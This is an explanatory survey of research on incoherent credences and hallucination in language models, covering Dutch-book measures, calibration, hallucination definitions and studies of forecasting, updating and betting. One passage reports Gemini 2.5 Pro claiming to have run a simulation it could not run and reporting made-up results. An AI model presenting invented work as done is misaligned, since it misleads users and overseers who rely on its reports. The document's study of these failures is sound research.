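# Incoherent beliefs and hallucination detection in language models and world models

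## What is an incoherent belief, and what would it mean to refuse one?

A large language model is a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Most of the models that people talk to have also been fine-tuned, which means they were trained further using human ratings or similar signals that reward some answers over others. Such a model can answer questions on almost any subject, but it can make two kinds of error that are easily confused. It can give answers to related questions that cannot all be right. For example, it might say in one conversation that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70 per cent, and in another that the chance of a dry day tomorrow is 50 per cent. It can also state a falsehood as confidently as it states facts, which is roughly what people mean by a hallucination.

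Incoherence and falsehood overlap only in part. If a model gives two unhedged answers that contradict each other, at least one is false, even if the reader can't tell which. But a false answer need not contradict anything else the model outputs. Checking for contradictions therefore requires no knowledge of the facts, but it misses every error the model makes consistently, because it only compares the model's answers with each other. World models, which learn to predict the next state or video frame instead of the next word, can have both problems. A generated video can contradict itself from one frame to the next, or it can consistently show something that could not happen.

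### Belief as an answer

"Belief" here means the answer or probability a model gives when asked about a claim. This definition assumes nothing about an inner state behind the answer. A belief expressed as a number between 0 and 1 is called a credence.

There is still more than one way to get the number. The simplest is to ask the model for a probability in words. Hofweber, Hase and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, work from the model's next-token probabilities instead. They pose the question "Is it the case that p?", add up the probability of every continuation that assents ("yes", "indeed") and of every one that dissents, and ignore evasions. Writing as(p) and ds(p) for the two totals, they define the credence as

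$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

If a model puts a probability of 0.6 on assenting to p, 0.2 on dissenting and 0.2 on changing the subject, its credence in p is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. This formula doesn't force the credences in p and not-p to add up to 1, so we can test whether they do. Hofweber and colleagues call a credence measured this way "revealed belief" and accept that the measure fails for a model that has learned to lie.

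One can also estimate a model's credence by asking it the same question many times and taking the share of runs that give a particular answer. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, point out that this share equals the model's credence only if variation between runs reflects doubt about the world and not merely the randomness of sampling. The methods can give different numbers for the same model and claim, so a finding of incoherence applies to a model as measured by a particular method.

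### Coherence, accuracy and calibration

A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution could have produced all of them. Coherence concerns only how the credences fit together, so a coherent forecaster can still be completely wrong. Suppose someone gives probability 1 to a die landing on six and 0 to every other face, and the die lands on two. The forecast was coherent because a probability distribution can put all its weight on six. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) gives the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150 per cent.

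Accuracy is closeness to the truth, and the usual measure of it for probabilities is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false). A credence of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim is true and 0.64 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25, and the fifteen language models that Andrews and Sarkar asked about next-day stock returns scored between 0.1966 and 0.2157.

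On the six claims about the die, the forecaster who was sure of a six scores 0.333. Another forecaster gives 0.2 to each face, which is incoherent because the credences add up to 1.2, and scores 0.14. So an incoherent forecaster can be far more accurate than a coherent one. Hofweber and colleagues rely on a more modest guarantee, a theorem that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998. It says that for any incoherent set of credences, there is a coherent set with a lower Brier score whatever happens. For the second forecaster, one such set is one sixth for each face, which scores 0.139, about a thousandth lower, whichever face comes up.

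Calibration is another separate property, and it does not imply coherence. A model is calibrated if about a fraction p of the claims to which it gives confidence p are true. (Generative calibration, which requires only that a pretrained model's output probabilities match the frequencies of its training text, is weaker.) Suppose a model is asked ten yes/no questions, five of which have the answer yes. In English, it gives "yes" a probability of 1 for those five and 0 for the rest. In French, it gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 for all ten. Both sets of answers are calibrated, since half of the claims at 0.5 are true, and so are the twenty answers pooled together. Yet the model gives the same true claim a credence of 1 in English and 0.5 in French. If it traded bets at those prices, a bettor could buy a bet on the claim at the French price, sell it at the English one, and profit whether or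 not the claim was true (a Dutch book).

The definition of coherence in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) requires the same credence in a claim across formats and languages. One could object that a model asked in two languages amounts to two forecasters, each with its own evidence, because the language and style of internet text carry information about what its author thinks. Dragonevskiy replies that the person asking chooses the language freely and that the choice is no evidence about the claim. That seems right for a user's factual question, provided the translation preserves the meaning.

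Calibration also depends on the collection of questions. Matta and colleagues describe a model that is right, say, 60 per cent of the time and gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. The model is perfectly calibrated on the whole collection but badly calibrated on the hard questions alone, and its confidence doesn't help anyone tell a good answer from a bad one. Measuring calibration also requires known outcomes, whereas checking coherence does not. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) draws this contrast in proposing coherence as a test for models.

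AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the common measure of how well a detector tells right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that the detector gives a random wrong answer a higher suspicion score than a random right one. Suppose two wrong answers score 0.9 and 0.3, and two right answers score 0.4 and 0.1. The wrong answer scores higher in three of the four possible wrong-right pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. On 1,500 factual questions, Matta and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.825 for confidence based on agreement among sixteen runs, compared with 0.559 and 0.596 for two methods that have the model judge its own answer.

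AUROC depends only on how a model's confidences rank its answers, so halving every confidence leaves it unchanged but can ruin calibration. In practice, calibration can improve while AUROC gets worse. Matta and colleagues compared Llama-3.1-70B with a version trained further on human feedback, in a smaller test with 200 questions per task. Calibration error fell from 0.365 to 0.325, while AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, no better than chance. They also claim that calibration is orthogonal to coherence, because interventions that lower calibration error leave violations of the probability axioms unchanged, but their results are more mixed. Telling a small Llama model to think step by step cut calibration error by 22 per cent and barely changed a measure of sensitivity to rewording, from 0.498 to 0.488. But it also reduced a clear form of incoherence, the gap between the model's confidence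 in a two-step answer and the product of its confidences in the steps, by 41 per cent.

### Do coherence norms apply to language models?

Philosophers disagree about whether we can demand coherence of a language model. Hofweber and colleagues take truth to be the standard of correctness for belief, so a false belief is defective in a way that a false daydream is not. Pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, rewards the model only for matching that text, which contradicts itself. An inner state can therefore be false and still serve its purpose, if it predicts the text well. They conclude that a merely pretrained model, like a toaster, is neither rational nor irrational. Fine-tuning for truthfulness changes this, because truth becomes one of the standards for the model's inner states, and Joyce's theorem gives anything held to that standard a reason to be coherent.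 The argument is weakest where it treats training on human ratings as training for truth, since raters reward what they believe to be true, and Hofweber and colleagues leave that problem open. They also grant that a contradiction in a real model is hard to interpret, because it may be a failure to be coherent as the norm requires or faithful learning from contradictory text.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, require more than a model's answers before attributing beliefs to it. They look for a pattern in its internal activations that meets four standards. The pattern should be accurate on questions where the model ought to know the answer, coherent, and uniform across subject areas, and the model should use it in producing output. They doubt that behaviour alone will reveal stable beliefs. We can find out which of two claims a person thinks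 is more likely by offering them a dollar if the one they pick is true, but a model cannot receive the dollar and may not care about it. Coherence can be tested without knowing the truth. For example, a model's credences that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even and that it is odd should add up to 1, although nobody knows which it is. Herrmann and Levinstein think coherence is too weak by itself, because other properties of sentences, such as being believed by most Westerners, have much the same logical structure as truth.

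*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides newer evidence on their doubt about behaviour. Smolin and Wilder took 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in the party game Werewolf, and predicting the results of social-science experiments. They gave each model sixteen differently framed questions and decisions about every case. They then inferred a single degree of belief, expressed as a number, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For highly capable models, the predictions put answers in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weaker models. In the best models, a single stated probability had more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the answers together, which is some support for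 treating a model's answer as its belief.

The experiment did not test whether a model's credences in different claims were consistent with each other, because each case involved only one unknown. The probability a model stated also depended on the run. In the two models that Smolin and Wilder examined for this, about half of the variation in stated probabilities for a case came from which chain of reasoning the model happened to produce beforehand. They also acknowledge that a sceptic can accept every figure and still deny that any of this is belief.

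Researchers can measure incoherence without settling which norms, if any, apply to a model. Either way, someone who asks a model the same question twice and gets incompatible answers cannot rely on both.

### Hallucination and its kinds

Researchers use the word "hallucination" loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviews the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35 per cent of these papers define it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors surveyed, all but one thought that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said they had done so in their own work.

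Here, a hallucination is a plausible, confidently stated output that is false or has no support in the source it should rest on. This is close to the strict definition that Kim and colleagues recommend, but it also includes unsupported statements. If a lawyer asks ChatGPT for precedents and it invents cases, those cases are hallucinations. "I don't know" is not a hallucination, and neither is a wrong guess that the model presents as a guess.

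A confabulation is a hallucination whose content changes arbitrarily when someone asks the same question again. This definition follows *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, a post from OATML, the Oxford machine-learning group that built a detector for such errors. Asked three times for the birth year of an obscure poet, a model might answer 1871, then 1884, then 1868. Whether these answers are incoherent depends on what counts as the belief. They contradict one another if each is read as a flat assertion, but if they are read together as a credence of one third in each year, they describe a coherent state of doubt that the model failed to express in any of its answers.

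A self-consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives every time it is asked the same question. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) introduced the term. Existing detection methods often miss these errors. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in ten runs out of ten, asking again will not expose the mistake.

A claim is grounded if a given document, retrieved evidence or an observation supports it. If a hospital letter lists only a penicillin allergy and a model's summary of the letter lists penicillin and latex, the claim about latex is ungrounded, even if the patient does have a latex allergy. A claim can also be grounded and false, as when a summary repeats a mistake in the letter. Early research on text generation used "hallucination" mainly to mean unfaithfulness to a source, and its use to mean factual error spread with large language models.

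Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" for an error that persists under every rewording and setting they try, which is nearly the opposite of OATML's usage. They call an error that some rewording corrects a "semantic illusion". OATML's test repeats the same prompt, whereas theirs also changes the wording, so the two tests can classify the same error differently. If a model gives the same wrong answer ten times to one phrasing and the right answer to another, the error is self-consistent on the first phrasing and a semantic illusion in Kim and colleagues' terms.

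### Five things that refusing can mean

"Refusing a belief" can refer to at least five different operations, all distinct from turning down a harmful request, which is what refusal usually means in AI safety. Suppose that a model, asked in separate conversations, gives 0.7 to the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia and 0.6 to the claim that Canberra is. At most one of them can be the capital, so these credences are incoherent because they sum to 1.3. The model also gives the higher credence to the wrong city.

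The model might reject a user's false claim. For example, the user writes, "Since Sydney is the capital, when did parliament first sit there?", and the model replies that the capital is Canberra. This corrects the user's statement, but it doesn't show how the model would answer a question without the mistake in it. A model that corrects the user could still give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.6 when asked for them.

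The model might instead abstain by answering "I don't know". This avoids a false answer but also gives up the chance of a true one, so a model that always abstained would be useless even though it never hallucinated.

Withholding a flagged answer can look the same to the user, but in this case the model does answer, and a filter outside it blocks the answer because a detector or a coherence check has flagged it. OATML lists refusing questions that a model is likely to get wrong among the uses of its detector. The errors a filter catches depend on the signal it uses. A filter that looks for disagreement between runs will block the poet's three birth years but let through the answer "Sydney" when the model gives it every time. A check on the two credences would catch the 0.7 and 0.6.

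A program can also adjust the probabilities afterwards. The nearest coherent pair to 0.7 and 0.6 is 0.55 and 0.45, which removes the conflict but still gives Sydney the higher probability. The adjustment improves the Brier score over the two claims from 0.325 to 0.3025. Dragonevskiy proves that moving incoherent credences to the nearest coherent ones lowers the Brier score in every possible world.

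Finally, a developer can train the model so that the conflict does not arise. In *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, Matta, Naphade and Zou do this by penalising credences that a bettor could exploit.

Each of these can succeed where the others fail, and removing conflicts between a model's beliefs is little evidence that those beliefs are true. Training could leave the model assigning probability 1 to Sydney and 0 to Canberra, which is wrong but as coherent as the reverse. Dragonevskiy, who trained models of up to seven billion parameters against a similar betting adversary, reports that the training did not change factual hallucination. The largest model had close to zero incoherence but was almost totally confident on most questions, and Dragonevskiy attributes part of its apparent coherence to degeneration.

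## How incoherent are the beliefs that current language models state?

Many measurements of incoherence rest on a theorem that the mathematician Bruno de Finetti published in 1937. It applies when a forecaster gives probabilities to a finite list of events whose logical relations we know. Each probability serves as the price of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens. The probabilities are coherent if and only if nobody can combine bets at those prices into a guaranteed profit, called a Dutch book.

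One half of the theorem, that coherent prices never allow a Dutch book, is easy to prove. If all the prices come from a single probability distribution, every bet has an expected payoff of zero under that distribution, and so does every combination of bets. A combination that made money in every outcome would have a positive expected payoff, so there can't be one. The other half, that incoherent prices always allow a Dutch book, is harder to prove. Together, the two halves mean that searching every possible combination of bets is a complete test of coherence for the events on the list.

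### From a theorem to a measure

A bettor who has found a Dutch book can make the profit as large as they like by raising the stakes, so the raw profit doesn't measure how incoherent the forecaster is. Andrews and Sarkar therefore cap the total stake at 1. The arbitrage profit is the largest profit that the bettor can then guarantee.

Suppose a model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ to the events E₁ to Eₙ. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, and a negative stake means selling the bet instead of buying it. Let Mᵢⱼ be 1 if event Eᵢ happens in outcome j and 0 if it does not. The arbitrage profit is

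$$\ell_\infty(p) = \max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{j} \; \sum_{i} b_i \,(M_{ij} - p_i)$$

The sum is the bettor's net gain in outcome j. The minimum is the gain in the bettor's worst outcome, and the maximum is the largest that gain can be over all allowed stakes. A computer can solve this exactly as a linear program that maximises a number t, subject to the gain being at least t in every outcome and the stakes adding up to no more than 1.

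Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a model's forecasts of a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. The model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to a return between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to a return between −1 and 1. The first two ranges don't overlap and together make up the third, so their probabilities should add up to 0.8167, but they add up to 0.7833. At these probabilities, a bettor can buy a bet that pays a third of a unit on each narrow range, for 0.2611 in total, and sell a bet of the same size on the wide range for 0.2722. If the return falls in the wide range, the bettor collects a third on one of the narrow bets and pays out a third on the wide one. If it falls outside, none of the bets pay out. Either way, the bettor keeps the difference of 0.0111.

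The arbitrage profit also equals the distance from the model's forecast to the nearest coherent one, measured as the largest change to any single probability. In the example, raising each narrow range by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount gives 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, where the first two add up to the third apart from rounding. The largest change can't be any smaller, because the three changes together must close a gap of 0.0334.

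The two quantities are equal because of the minimax theorem. Suppose a bettor picks stakes, an opponent picks a probability distribution over the outcomes, and the score is the bettor's expected gain. The theorem says that the value of this game is the same whoever moves first. If the bettor moves first, the opponent's best reply is to pick the outcome that is worst for the bettor, and the value is the arbitrage profit. If the opponent moves first, the bettor's best reply is to put the whole stake on the event whose price is furthest from its probability under the opponent's distribution. The opponent therefore picks the distribution that makes this largest gap as small as possible, and that gap is the distance to the nearest coherent forecast.

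An arbitrage profit of 0.2 means that any coherent forecast would differ from the model's by at least 20 percentage points on some event. Adding an event to the list can raise the profit but never lower it, so we should only compare models that answered the same questions.

### Stock forecasts from fifteen models

Researchers tested language models for coherence before they used this measure. *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (Zhu and Griffiths, 2024) asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two Llama 2 models about 24 pairs of events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. It combined their answers into sums that should equal zero under probability theory, such as P(A) + P(B and not A) − P(A or B). All four models deviated from zero, and the size of the deviation depended on how many more terms were added than subtracted, as it does in people's judgments.

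Zhu and Griffiths attribute the pattern to a pull towards 0.5. On their account, a judge draws N mental samples of an event and combines them with a prior of strength β that favours neither answer. For an underlying probability θ, the average answer is then (Nθ + β)/(N + 2β). With N = 10 and β = 1, the coherent probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 become 0.333, 0.25 and 0.5, and the sum above comes to 0.083 instead of 0. The larger models in each family were less incoherent, but none was fully coherent.

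In the stock example, the model gave the wide range a higher probability than the sum of its parts, whereas a pull towards 0.5 would have had the opposite effect. One example can't show how common this is, but it suggests that the human-like bias seen in 2024 doesn't fully explain the incoherence of newer models.

Andrews and Sarkar's study is much larger, with 365,100 forecasts from fifteen models, including Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Flash. They drew 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, giving 100 "stock-days". For each stock-day, they showed the model 60 days of past returns without naming the company. They divided the next day's possible returns into four ranges, with boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations. These ranges can be combined into 14 events that are neither impossible nor certain, and the model gave a probability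 for each event in a separate session. The separate sessions imitate ordinary use, where different people ask related questions in unconnected conversations.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, had the lowest mean arbitrage profit, at 0.0021. This is small in practical terms, since changing the forecasts by about 0.2 percentage points on average would make them coherent. But it is far more than rounding could produce, because the models reported four decimal places and rounding could account for at most 0.00005. The model's profit was at least 0.005 on 15 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on 6 of them. Mistral Small 3.2 had the highest mean profit, at 0.1994, and its forecasts were typically about 20 percentage points away from any coherent set on at least one event.

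Incoherence therefore varied about a hundredfold between models, whereas Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in arbitrage profit and only 32 in Brier score. Next-day stock returns are so hard to predict that even an excellent forecaster would score little better than a mediocre one, which probably explains part of the narrow range of Brier scores. Some of the models may also have seen the outcomes in training, which could make them look more accurate than they are. This would not make them incoherent, because a model that had memorised every outcome would give coherent answers of 0 and 1.

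A year-old open-weight model was more coherent than much newer and more capable ones. However, Andrews and Sarkar used each provider's default reasoning settings, so some models may have reasoned more than others before answering. They also chose GPT-OSS-120B for their detailed experiments partly because it had looked unusually coherent in early trials on other data.

### Is it just noise?

A model that samples its answers at random could look incoherent only because of noise in each answer. To test this, Andrews and Sarkar put every question to GPT-OSS-120B five times, and 95 per cent of the answers were identical across all five runs. Averaging the five answers before computing the profit reduced it only modestly. Most of this model's incoherence therefore persists when the questions are repeated, as a self-consistent error does, but the fault lies in how its answers to different questions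 fit together.

The incoherence also depends systematically on which questions are asked. When Andrews and Sarkar added 16 questions about what two stocks would do jointly, the mean profit rose by 0.0024, more than the model's entire baseline. Extra questions can only raise the measure, so they also compared two sets of eight questions. In one set, four joint events together made up exactly one of the single-stock events. In the other, the joint events were spread out so that they didn't fully make up any single-stock event. The first set produced 0.001 more profit than the second, and 0.0021 more in a similar test with two days instead of two stocks.

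Changes to the prompt had larger effects. Andrews and Sarkar inserted one of seven short notes from the person asking for the forecast, such as a remark that they had drunk coffee that morning or that their phone battery was at 70 per cent. Most of the notes increased incoherence significantly, and some increased it by an order of magnitude. Incoherence rose most when the user expressed optimism about the stock, and when the user admitted to knowing little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of around 70 per cent. One possible explanation is that a number in the prompt shifts every answer towards it. If the probabilities of an event and of its opposite both move towards 0.7, they will add up to more than 1. Even a forecaster who reasonably treated the user's optimism as weak evidence about the stock should have given coherent answers, because the same note accompanied all 14 questions.

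Relevant information did not reliably help either. Giving the model a count of how many past returns fell in each range made its forecasts more coherent. Telling it to count the returns itself and then apply judgment made the forecasts much less coherent, and so did adding a news headline about the company.

Asking about all 14 events in a single query was the only change that nearly eliminated the problem. The remaining profit was about what rounding would produce. So GPT-OSS-120B can give coherent probabilities when asked about all the events together, but its answers to the same questions asked one at a time are incoherent. Andrews and Sarkar ran these prompt experiments on this model only, and the whole study concerns stock returns. They have not shown that the ranking of the fifteen models would stay the same if the questions were asked differently.

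### Separate conversations and shared ones

Evidence from a different domain supports this. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested three models on questions about politics, technology and markets. They used ten scenarios for each of three requirements: that the probabilities of an event and its opposite sum to 1, that a more demanding event is no more probable than a less demanding one, and that two wordings of the same event get the same probability. The table shows some answers that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave in separate chats. The last column shows Andrews and Sarkar's measure for each pair of answers.

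| First question | Answer | Second question | Answer | Guaranteed profit per unit staked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will a Democrat win the 2028 US presidential election? | 50% | Will someone who is not a Democrat win it? | 55% | 0.025 |
| Will China blockade or quarantine Taiwan before September 2026? | 35% | Will China not do so? | 88% | 0.115 |
| Will Russia hold 70% or more of Donbass when October 2026 ends? | 60% | Will it hold 75% or more? | 80% | 0.10 |
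| Will an India–Pakistan conflict cause at least 1,000 deaths before 2027? | 3% | Will the death toll reach four figures? | 10% | 0.035 |

When each question had its own chat, more than half of the scenarios contained a violation for almost every combination of model and requirement. When the questions came one after another in the same chat, the rate fell to 10 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one of 30 scenarios for Gemma 4 31B. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have no lasting representation shared across separate conversations.

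The improvement may have a simpler explanation. A model that has just answered 35 per cent has that answer in its context and can subtract it from 100. The two answers would then be coherent, but that wouldn't show that the model would give either one in a fresh chat. Coherence within one conversation is still useful to a user, but two users who ask related questions separately could still get incoherent answers.

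The rates across chats may also overstate the problem. Filbry and colleagues count any deviation as a violation, so a gap of one percentage point counts as much as a gap of fifty. They also sampled answers with some randomness, which could produce small violations by itself. And at least one pair of wordings is not equivalent. One question asks whether courts will block a set of restrictions on postal voting, and the other asks whether courts will strike them down. A court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down, so it is coherent for Qwen 2.5 to give 70 per cent to the first and 60 per cent to the second. These problems are less likely to explain the gaps of 20 points or more in the table.

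### Factual questions

Models also give confidences for questions of settled fact, not just for forecasts. CoherenceBench, a set of tests by Matta and colleagues, covers these questions. In its best-known result, a model gave lower confidence to a logically easier question than to a harder one 31 per cent of the time.

The test uses two-step questions, such as "In which state was the director of this film born?" Matta and colleagues asked a Qwen reasoning model the full question, then asked only the second step, supplying the correct answer to the first (here, the director's name). They measured confidence as the share of sixteen runs that agreed on an answer. They argue that confidence should never fall when the model is given the first answer, because anyone who can answer the full question should also be able to answer the second step alone. The model's confidence fell on 31.0 per cent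 of the questions.

However, some of these cases may be coherent. Suppose a model is 90 per cent sure that a famous director made the film and certain that he was born in Ohio. It then answers "Ohio" to the full question with a confidence of 0.9. If the real director is someone obscure whose birthplace the model is unsure of, its confidence should drop when it is given his name, because the hint corrects a false belief without making the question easier. Matta and colleagues treat the logical relation as guaranteed by the way the dataset was built, but it holds only in situations where the first step has the answer they supply. The same objection applies to their test that compares confidence in the full answer with the product of the confidences in the two steps. Sampling error adds to the problem, since a share based on sixteen runs can easily move by a run or two. The 31 per cent is therefore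 better read as a rate of suspicious cases than of proven incoherence.

How incoherent a model appears depends as much on how its confidence is measured as on the model itself. When the same model stated its confidence in words, its violation rate on this test fell to 4.9 per cent. The rate fell because the model reported near-certainty about almost everything, which left little room for one confidence to exceed another, rather than because it was more coherent. It did badly on a different test, which requires the confidences in all the distinct answers to a question to add up to 1. The stated confidences missed that total by 5.06 on average, which is roughly what would happen if a model gave six different answers over sixteen runs and was certain of each. Confidence measured by agreement between runs always passes this second test, because shares of runs add up to 1. But with that measure,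 two phrasings of the same question gave confidences 0.163 apart on average.

### Changing beliefs in response to evidence

Coherence also constrains how beliefs change over time. If a forecaster knows that a medical test is coming, the probability it gives now should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. Otherwise a bettor can make a guaranteed profit by trading with it before and after the test.

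*Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) shows that if a forecaster can't bet more than it owns, the largest share of its wealth that a bettor can be sure of taking is D/(1 + D). Here D is the distance between the forecaster's current forecast and the one it expects to hold after updating. For a yes/no event, D is the difference between the two probabilities. If a forecaster gives a probability of 0.6 now but would give 0.5 on average after updating, D is 0.1 and a bettor can be sure of taking about 9 per cent of its wealth, even if neither forecast is inaccurate.

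Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?*, checked this requirement on four medical tasks, including diagnosing diabetes and structural heart disease. They asked each model for the probability of the disease, its probability given each possible value of a further piece of evidence, and the probability of each value. Suppose a model gives diabetes a probability of 0.3 overall, 0.6 if blood glucose is high and 0.1 if it is low, and gives high and low glucose equal probability. The weighted average is 0.35, which is 0.05 more than the model's overall figure. Relative to their stated probabilities, the models usually had much larger gaps of this kind than a conventional statistical model trained on the true probabilities. The four systems tested included GPT-5 with high and with minimal reasoning, and none was consistently the best.

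An earlier study, *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025), tested how seven models revise a probability when they receive new evidence, using 767 patient records from a diabetes dataset. Each model received a random part of a record and stated a probability of diabetes, then received the rest and stated a second probability. Each model also stated how likely the new measurements would be if the patient did or did not have diabetes. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, combines these likelihoods with the first probability to give the second probability the model should have stated.

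The mean squared gap between the stated and calculated probabilities was 0.06 for Llama 3.1 8B and between 0.11 and 0.25 for the other six models. Pal and colleagues convert these to mismatches of about 24 to 50 percentage points, although their abstract gives the largest average difference as 30. For every model except GPT-4o, the probability stated after the model received the full record predicted the diagnosis less accurately than both the calculated probability and the one stated before the extra measurements.

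This test was harsh. The models had to answer with a single character, which left no room to work anything out, and the researchers read the probabilities from the model's weights on "T" and "F". Even a doctor would struggle to say how likely a particular set of measurements is in a diabetic patient.

Filbry and colleagues provide newer evidence that models state much more accurate probabilities when they can reason before answering. They invented worlds containing fictional proteins, gave the model the exact statistical properties of each protein, and asked it to work out which one a series of measurements came from. In one case with four candidates, the correct probabilities after the first measurement were 0.967 for one protein and 0.033 for another. Gemma 4 31B gave 0.643 and 0.357 without reasoning, and the correct figures to three decimal places with it. In the simple version of these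 worlds, the models that could reason stayed close to the correct probabilities however many measurements they were given.

A harder version had no exact formula for the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this and correctly named random simulation as the way to estimate it. Gemini could not run a simulation, but in one case it hallucinated one and reported the results. The reported probabilities summed to 1 and looked entirely coherent, but they included 0.847 for a protein whose correct probability was 0.261. Once Gemini could run code, it wrote a working simulation and gave 0.266 for the same protein.

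These experiments supply every probability the model needs, so they mainly test whether it can calculate with given numbers. Filbry and colleagues came closer to testing a model's own beliefs with Twenty Questions, in which the model guesses an animal from yes/no answers. They compared its beliefs after several questions with those implied by its own judgments about which answers fit each animal. Reasoning substantially reduced the mismatch for all three models that supported it, and Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. So the poor updating that Pal and colleagues found seems to come largely from older models and forced short answers. The contradictions between separate chats are harder to explain this way, because they also appeared in reasoning models.

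### Beliefs that drift without evidence

If a model answers the same multiple-choice question several times in a row, it receives no new evidence, only its own previous answers. Its belief may vary from one sequence of answers to another, but the average across sequences should equal its initial belief. Statisticians call this the martingale property.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on common-sense questions. For each question, they told the model to produce a long sequence of answers and computed its exact probability for each option before every new answer. The average probabilities shifted markedly over about the first five answers and then levelled off. When they put five answers from ordinary independent runs into the prompt at the start, most of the early drift disappeared.

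Kim, Lee and colleagues suggest that the sequence of earlier answers summarizes the model's uncertainty. If the answers so far are mostly C with an occasional A, the next prediction tends to reflect that mix. They say they don't fully understand the mechanism. They also note that a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but doesn't prove it. The average would also level off if the model had merely started copying its earlier answers, and the model could then settle on a wrong option as easily as the right one.

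This result is a reason for caution when eliciting a model's credences. A model's credence after it has given five answers can differ from its credence before it gave any, even though nothing relevant has changed, and a user who asks once sees only the initial credence.

### Stated beliefs and actions

A model can state coherent probabilities and still not act on them. Pal and colleagues asked seven models for probabilities on 366 open questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed them a market price for each and had them place a bet. A model that gives an event a probability of 60 per cent should bet that it will happen if the market's probability is 45. In every version of the test, each model bet in line with its stated belief at most 79 per cent of the time, and the GPT models often bet against their stated beliefs in a majority of cases.

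Most of the models could bet correctly on a fair coin, so the mismatches don't mainly come from an inability to work out which side to take. The bets weren't random either, since each model chose the same side about 85 to 90 per cent of the time when the researchers changed the goal it was supposed to maximise. Another possible explanation is that the models revised their probabilities after seeing the market price. Moving part of the way towards the price would make a bet smaller without reversing it. But a model that adopted the price completely would have no reason to prefer either side and would still have to bet, which could explain some of the mismatches.

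Yamin and colleagues found a closer connection between stated probabilities and choices in medical decisions. In separate contexts, they asked models for the probability of a disease and for a choice between diagnosing it, ruling it out and deferring. Their test assumes that a rational agent's choice carries no more information about the patient's true condition than its stated probability does. If the choice carries more, the agent must have used something it didn't report. All sixteen combinations of model and task failed, though often mildly. Knowing the true condition improved predictions of the model's choice by less than 1 per cent in some cases and by more than 20 per cent in the worst. This broadly agrees with Smolin and Wilder's finding that, in the best models, a stated probability carries most of the information about related decisions.

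Stating coherent probabilities and acting on them appear to be separate abilities. The models whose decisions best matched their stated probabilities did not consistently have the smallest gaps on the weighted-average test. For example, GPT-5 with high reasoning never became significantly less likely to choose a diagnosis as the probability it stated for that diagnosis rose, but it did not stand out on the weighted-average test.

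### Coherence, calibration and accuracy in practice

Across the fifteen models that Andrews and Sarkar tested, the more coherent ones tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91 between arbitrage profit and Brier score (1 would mean identical rankings). They note that Paleka and colleagues found a similar relationship in 2025. This makes coherence a useful early indicator of accuracy when outcomes are not yet known. Andrews and Sarkar used it on forecasts of returns two, five and ten years ahead, and found mean profits of 0.007 to 0.008 for GPT-OSS-120B. But a correlation between models doesn't show that making a particular model more coherent would make it much more accurate, because better training could improve both without either causing the other.

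The relationship was less uniform in Pal and colleagues' results. Models that followed Bayes' rule more closely were also better calibrated and more accurate on the diabetes task, with rank correlations of 0.96 for both. The correlation between calibration and how well a model's bets matched its beliefs ranged from −0.46 to 0.25, depending on how the researchers measured belief and what the model was supposed to maximise. With only seven models, a rank correlation must be about 0.79 or larger to be statistically significant by the usual test, so the negative figures are weak evidence that better-calibrated models bet less consistently with their beliefs. They do show that good calibration on a fixed set of questions is not enough to infer that a model will act on its beliefs.

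Matta and colleagues claim that better calibration leaves incoherence in place, and their comparison of methods gives this some support. Confidence stated in words violated the hint test far less often than agreement between runs, but its calibration error was about three times as large (0.778 compared with 0.251). Anyone who chose a method by the hint test alone would have picked the one whose confidence was least trustworthy. This is one reason to report the properties side by side, as *JevBench* (2026) does. It checks a model's answers against 50 relations specified in advance, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers, and reports accuracy separately.

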